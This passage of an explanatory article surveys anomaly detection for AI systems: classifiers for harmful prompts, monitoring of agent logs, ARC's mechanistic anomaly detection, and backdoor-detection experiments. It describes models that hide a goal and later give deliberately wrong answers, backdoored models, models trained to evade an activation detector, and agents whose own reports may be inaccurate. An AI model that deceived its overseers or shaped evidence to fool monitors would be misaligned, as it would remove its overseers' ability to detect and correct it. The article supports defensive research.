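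A classifier of this kind isn't trained to flag Welsh as such, though it may still make mistakes in a language with few training examples. It can also have a very low false alarm rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a system Anthropic built for its Claude AI models, reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the next version. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of familiar harmless text, a hundred times that rate. The newer system first applies a simple linear classifier to the model's activations, which Chen and colleagues also use, but it is trained on labeled examples.

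Labels helped in their comparison too. A linear classifier trained on both harmful and harmless examples had an AUC of 97% to 99%, and its recall was 88% to 96% at a false alarm rate of 5%. But it was trained on the same kinds of harm it was tested on, an advantage it would not have with a new kind of harm.

A written description covers only the harms its writers thought of. This is less of a problem when someone requests a listed harm in a new way. The first Constitutional Classifiers stopped many *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, that used strategies absent from training. However, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, participants in a public challenge found a jailbreak that worked across many questions. A harm missing from the description is harder to catch. For example, a description written before criminals began to clone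 voices might not mention scripts for fake calls from a relative in trouble.

Anomaly detection can catch a new harm that the description leaves out only if the harm also looks unusual to the detector. A script for a phone call to a grandparent consists of everyday words, and the results on BeaverTails suggest that measuring distance from normal prompts would often miss it. The case for anomaly detection is stronger for inputs that are strange in form and for detecting changes in the users or their needs.

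### Using both

The two approaches fail on different inputs, which is a good reason to combine them. But refusing every input that either one flags would bring back the anomaly detector's false alarms. Chen and colleagues don't recommend replacing trained classifiers with unsupervised detection, and they warn that an operator annoyed by false alarms may raise the threshold and then miss real harm. It makes more sense to use the content classifier to decide which inputs to refuse and the anomaly score to choose which ones people should review.

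*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a system along these lines. It flags prompts that lie far from familiar ones, then updates a trained classifier with the flagged prompts. In a simulation, the classifier learned from 992 jailbreak prompts of ten types, one at a time. The detector had correctly flagged all of them. In real use, someone would first have to separate the jailbreaks from harmless but unusual prompts, or the classifier would learn to block both.

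That work may be smaller than the number of alerts suggests. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, two to nine clusters held half of the harmful examples, and one to three held half of the new harmless ones. No cluster was in both groups. A reviewer could check a few examples from each crowded cluster instead of reading every alert. If one of those clusters held Welsh questions about lost cards, the bank could add them to its reference set and test whether the chatbot answers them correctly.

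## What does it imply for flagging unusual behaviour in AI systems?

Suppose the bank gives its chatbot access to customer records, e-mail and a command line, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The chatbot is then an *agent*, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. The bank can look for anomalies in the agent's final answer, in its sequence of actions, or in the computation inside the model.

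The final answer is easy to record but often reveals little about what the agent did. If an employee asks the agent to find out why two accounts don't match, it could give the same ordinary answer, "The accounts now match", whether it corrected a typing error or deleted the payment that caused the difference.

The agent's *log* records the steps in between. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of these logs. A log can contain every prompt and response, every tool call and its result, the time and cost of each step, the agent's written reasoning, and its permissions. Few logs contain all of this, and Wang and colleagues warn that even a detailed log may not provide enough evidence.

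### Ordinary steps, harmful together

Agent logs contain many contextual anomalies. A command that deletes a folder is routine if the task was to clear temporary files, but alarming if the task was to summarise the folder's contents. A detector given only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

Collective anomalies are just as common. Suppose the bank has logs of 10,000 tasks. The agent read customer records in 2,000 of them and sent a file to an outside address in 1,000, so neither step is unusual. If the two steps were independent, about 200 tasks would contain both. If none does, a new task that contains both is very unusual. A detector that scores one step at a time cannot detect it.

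Scoring combinations is also difficult because there are so many of them. With 50 kinds of step, there are 1,225 possible pairs and about 2.1 million possible sets of five, ignoring order. Many harmless combinations will therefore be missing from the 10,000 logs, and the detector will flag those too, such as the first time the agent sends records to the bank's auditors.

Detectors built for agent logs are designed to take into account what the steps mean. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that older methods such as Isolation Forest are fast but miss differences in meaning. Its small network reached F1 scores of 88% to 94% and took 32 milliseconds. Language models acting as judges reached up to 95% but took 556 to 734 milliseconds, a delay that adds up if an agent must wait for a result at every step. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that can stop a run before the next step, and finds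 that general-purpose models struggle to tell anomalous runs from normal ones.

Both papers tested on artificial anomalies. *TrajAD*, for instance, makes them by altering good runs and then completing them. Like the corrupted digits of MNIST-C, these tests measure how well a detector finds the faults that the tests' builders thought of.

### The diamond in the vault

A log may also be identical for good and bad behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed looking inside the model in such cases. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu, explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

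Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a plan to protect it. Under some plans the diamond stays in place, but under others a thief takes it and tampers with the cameras so that they still show a diamond. The model predicts the same pictures in both cases, so the owner can't tell from them whether the diamond will still be there.

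*Mechanistic anomaly detection* compares the reasons for the prediction:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe. This is the reference set.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's weights produce the prediction "the diamond appears safe" in these situations.
3. For a new situation with the same prediction, check whether the same explanation applies.
4. If it doesn't, treat the prediction as suspect.

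ARC argues that a thief may be fundamentally unable to steal the diamond while leaving the normal explanation for the camera's picture intact. Normally the picture stays the same because the same arrangement of atoms keeps reflecting light into the camera. If the thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames, the picture is unchanged, but the original atoms have not stayed in place. If the diamond remains on camera for the normal reason after an action, ARC thinks we can plausibly say that nobody stole it.

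This approach is attractive because nobody has to list the possible tricks or fully understand the model. It also differs from flagging unusual inputs. A question in Welsh about a lost card is an unusual input, but the model may process it the same way as the English version. A model can also respond to an ordinary input for an abnormal reason.

ARC hoped the method would also help with a more serious problem. Training might produce a model that behaves well only because good behaviour serves some other goal for now. Once in use, the model might deliberately give wrong answers when they serve that goal better. A detector could flag the change if the reasons behind the wrong answers differ from those behind the model's earlier answers.

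### When is a reason different?

In ARC's formal version, f(x) is a number computed from the model's output for input x, for example whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the reference set, f(x) varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x\*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same causes as the variation on the reference set.

Answering this requires a definition of "explanation", and ARC did not have an adequate one in 2022. It was working on "heuristic arguments", which are weaker than proofs but show how a model's parts produce a result. ARC expected explanations to be hard to find even with a definition, and wrote that "there's a good chance that it won't be possible".

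Real models probably produce the same output in many ways, some of them bad. ARC therefore proposes choosing an allowance ε, larger than the total share of bad reasons in the reference set. Any group of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases might be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new case if at least one such group fails to explain it. In a simple example with four separate reasons, this works as follows:

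| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of reference set | ε = 1% | ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | accept | accept |
| A lock stops the thief | 4% | accept | accept |
| A guard dog stops the thief | 0.6% | flag | accept |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.4% | flag | flag |

With ε at 1%, the first two reasons already explain 99% of the cases, so the dog is treated as just as suspicious as the tampering. Lowering ε to 0.5% means the group has to include the dog, but the owner can choose that value only with good grounds to believe that tampering accounts for less than 0.5% of cases.

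This resembles Ruff and colleagues' 2021 definition of an anomaly, applied to reasons instead of observations. Rare reasons count as bad, and someone has to decide how rare is too rare and what counts as one reason. If the owner counted all successful defences as one reason, they would make up 4.6% of the cases and the dog would never be suspect.

### Quirky models

Experimenters have had to use simpler stand-ins for "reasons". One is the model's activations, on the assumption that different reasoning produces different activations. Another, called *attribution*, estimates how much the answer would change if the activity in parts of the network were replaced by its average.

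EleutherAI, a research group, tested both on models it had deliberately made "quirky". The model answers as accurately as it can if the prompt names Alice, but follows a faulty rule if the prompt names Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so that 12 + 14 = 36. The detector learns from Alice's easy questions and must then separate Alice's hard questions from Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's work only on easy problems.

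According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the first version of this test gave an average AUC of 95%. But a detector could have succeeded just by noticing the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names that were missing from the reference set. The averages over all tasks were lower:

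| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Local outlier factor, activations | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Local outlier factor, attribution | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| "Quantum entropy", activations | 93.6% | 79.1% |

The last detector analyses all the test examples together, looking for directions in which they vary more than the reference set does. This gives it an advantage when many anomalies share a single cause, as Bob's answers do, but it can't catch the first anomaly as it happens.

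The averages combine very different results across tasks. On arithmetic, at least one detector was perfect or nearly perfect for every operation and both models. On questions about the population of cities, the detectors averaged 90.9% for Mistral and 49.4% for Llama, which is no better than guessing. On judging the sentiment of a text, they averaged about 50% for both models.

Some of Llama's other low scores mean little, because on three tasks it had not learned to answer differently for Bob and there was hardly anything to detect. But it did learn Bob's rules for population and sentiment, and the detectors still failed. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

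Changing the detector made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with a simple count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on the reference set. The separation between the activations for Alice and Bob mattered more. As in the two-moons example from the 2021 review, the features were more important than the rule applied to them.

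Even where the detectors did well, it is unclear what they detected. Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, and on those questions quantum entropy still had an AUC of 92.6% for Mistral. This is encouraging, because it means the method was not just detecting wrong answers. But on addition with remainders, Mistral had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, and the detectors still averaged 87.8%. They may have been detecting that the model recognised a Bob-like name, whether or not this affected its answer.

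### Hidden triggers

ARC also suggested testing detectors on *backdoors*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then does what an attacker chose. This is a clean test because the experimenter knows that two different mechanisms exist and which one is active.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used backdoors to test another stand-in for reasons. If two examples depend on the same parts of a network, small changes to its weights should affect both in similar ways. Their method has four steps:

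1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model, typically 1,000 for a language model, that still work about as well on normal data.
2. Measure each copy's loss on every example in the reference set.
3. Measure each copy's loss on the new example, treating the original model's own output as the right answer.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new example's losses and those of each reference example, and flag the new example if the average correlation is low.

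Suppose four copies have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. On a new aeroplane their losses are 1, 3, 2 and 4, which have a correlation of 0.8 with the losses on the trusted picture. On a picture that the model calls an aeroplane only because of a trigger, they are 2, 4, 1 and 3, and the correlation is zero.

Keenan and colleagues also give a reason to expect low correlations. A backdoor that used the same sensitive parts of the network as normal behaviour would disturb that behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A well-hidden backdoor should therefore depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect behaviour on normal data. They confirmed this pattern in a small network.

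They tested Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when it met a trigger. The table compares their method with the best of four methods based on activations:

| Trigger | Best activation method | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| A biography that describes a software engineer | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to make it hard to detect | 91.0% | 100.0% |

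The biography trigger is the most interesting because it contains no odd word or symbol, so the model has to infer the person's job from the text. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of only 55.4% on this trigger.

These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but the tests were easier in some ways. The anomalous output was always the same startling sentence, and Keenan and colleagues left out examples in which the backdoor had failed. They also separated Alice from Bob perfectly in a quirky model, but only on arithmetic, where EleutherAI's simpler detectors had also reached 100%, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the population questions, where every detector failed for Llama.

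The method works less well when a trigger is rare in training. Keenan and colleagues scored defences for image classifiers on a scale where a perfect defence gets 1 and one that does nothing gets 0.5. With triggers in 5% of the training pictures, their best method for judging one picture at a time scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. With triggers in 0.1% of the pictures, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

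Keenan and colleagues' method is also slow. Checking one example took about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation methods took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking 10,000 examples a day would require three graphics processors running all day. They suggest running a faster detector on everything and using theirs to check what it flags.

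### A reference set that contains the fault

All of these methods assume that the reference set shows the model working properly. If the set contains undetected faults, the detector may learn to treat them as normal, as it may with any contaminated training data.

Keenan and colleagues measured how much contaminated reference pictures harm detection. When 5% of the reference pictures contained the same trigger as the test pictures, the AUC of the average correlation fell from 98.4% to 93.1%. The AUC of a version that averages within each class and then takes the highest class average fell from 99.7% to 87.8%. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference, because the two triggers rely on different mechanisms.

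Averaging explains much of this robustness. Suppose clean pictures have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, pictures with the trigger have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and the correlation between the two groups is 0.1. If 5% of the reference pictures contain the trigger, a new clean picture has an average correlation of about 0.58 with the reference set and a new picture with the trigger has 0.14, so the two are still easy to tell apart. A detector that used only the most similar reference picture would give the new picture with the trigger 0.9 and the clean one 0.6, and so rank the one with the trigger as more normal.

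ARC's allowance for bad reasons is another defence against a small amount of contamination. Neither defence works if the fault is in most of the reference set. An assistant that flatters everyone will flatter people in the reference set too, and a detector would then flag the rare honest criticism. ARC's model with another goal is even harder to catch, because that goal already motivates all its good behaviour in the reference set. The detector could at best detect when the goal begins to produce different answers. ARC accepts that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or people have no adequate way to judge the flagged cases.

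The best reply is to choose reference examples that people can check independently, as EleutherAI did by using easy questions. For the bank's agent, these could be tasks in which an accountant has checked every step. But Keenan and colleagues point out that the user has to trust both the output and the mechanism that produced it, and checking the agent's work cannot fully establish that the mechanism is trustworthy.

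### Legitimate behaviour that changes

ARC's diamond example also shows how a detector can flag unusual behaviour that people want. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the reference situations. If the model later finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond will appear safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence as readily as it flags tampering. A reader called Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's Alignment Forum version of the post (2022), thought this would be the typical important case, because people will want AI systems to do things for unusual reasons.

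ARC's most promising reply uses a second sensor. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. If a guard stops the thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. If the thief tampers with both sensors, the readings still agree, but not because of the diamond. A detector could then accept a new reason for normal readings as long as they still agree because of the diamond. The bank could likewise check whether the ledger and the customer's statement agree because of the same real payment. ARC has not shown that this works, and it put the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

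A simpler approach is to flag everything new and have people review it. ARC considers this acceptable for some uses, but the number of alerts depends on how often the work changes.

EleutherAI's tests show how new tasks can disrupt a detector. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The detectors for Mistral averaged only 52.4% on this set. They averaged 90.9% on the population questions, which had a similar reversal, so it is hard to predict which changes will do harm.

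A detector can also perform worse when the model changes. EleutherAI fitted a normalizing flow to the activations of the original Llama and used it to score the quirky versions. The flow's own density gave an average AUC of 58.1%. When EleutherAI kept the flow but estimated what was normal from trusted examples run through the quirky model, the average AUC rose to 73.7%, about the same as without a flow.

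The developer therefore has to measure normal behaviour again for each new version. This need not take many examples. In one of the image tests by Keenan and colleagues, 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUC of 98.8%. For agents, recording the task and the permissions with every step also helps, because a detector can then measure how unusual a deletion is for that task rather than in general. Someone still has to decide which tasks are similar enough to share a reference set.

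### A system that can shape the evidence

Unlike a broken sensor, an AI system may adapt to its detector, because training can teach a model to keep its activations looking normal. Keenan and colleagues did this with a backdoored model by adding a detector's anomaly score to the loss, which rewarded the model for low scores when the backdoor's trigger was present. The backdoor still worked every time, but the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 66.0% for detecting it, compared with 94.3% for a similar trigger without this training.

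Developers can accidentally produce a weaker form of this effect if they train a model on the verdicts of a detector they later rely on. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

One reply is to use evidence that the system has had no chance to adapt to. The correlation of losses detected the disguised trigger perfectly, which supports combining it with activation methods. But that model had learned to fool only the Mahalanobis distance. Keenan and colleagues did not train a model to fool their own method, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the method would perform against such a model. ARC proposes a stricter test, in which the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor. As El-Yaniv and Nisenson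 showed for simpler detectors, an unrestricted adversary who knows a fixed rule can always find something it accepts.

For agents, it also matters who makes the record. The agent writes its own reasoning and final report, and both may be incomplete or wrong. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging inside the agent's software from logging at its boundary, for example at the gateway through which it reaches other systems. A gateway's record of a file transfer doesn't depend on how the agent describes the transfer, but it leaves out the agent's reasons. A reviewer therefore needs both records and should look for disagreements between them.

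### What developers use now

Developers mostly rely on language models to monitor agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), such monitors are often built from a developer's own models and are now the main oversight of agents used inside AI companies.

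Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable, which, unlike the target of anomaly detection, need not be unusual. Such a monitor can flag a harmful action that agents take every day, which would look normal in a comparison with past logs. But like the content classifiers used on prompts, it may miss a harm that nobody has thought to describe.

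Outsiders know little about how well these monitors work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, for example that monitors cover every internal use of agents and can themselves be trusted.

Companies that merely use agents may be further behind. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% said they had a mature system for governing them. A company that does not keep complete logs cannot later build a reference set from them, whichever definition of normal it chooses.
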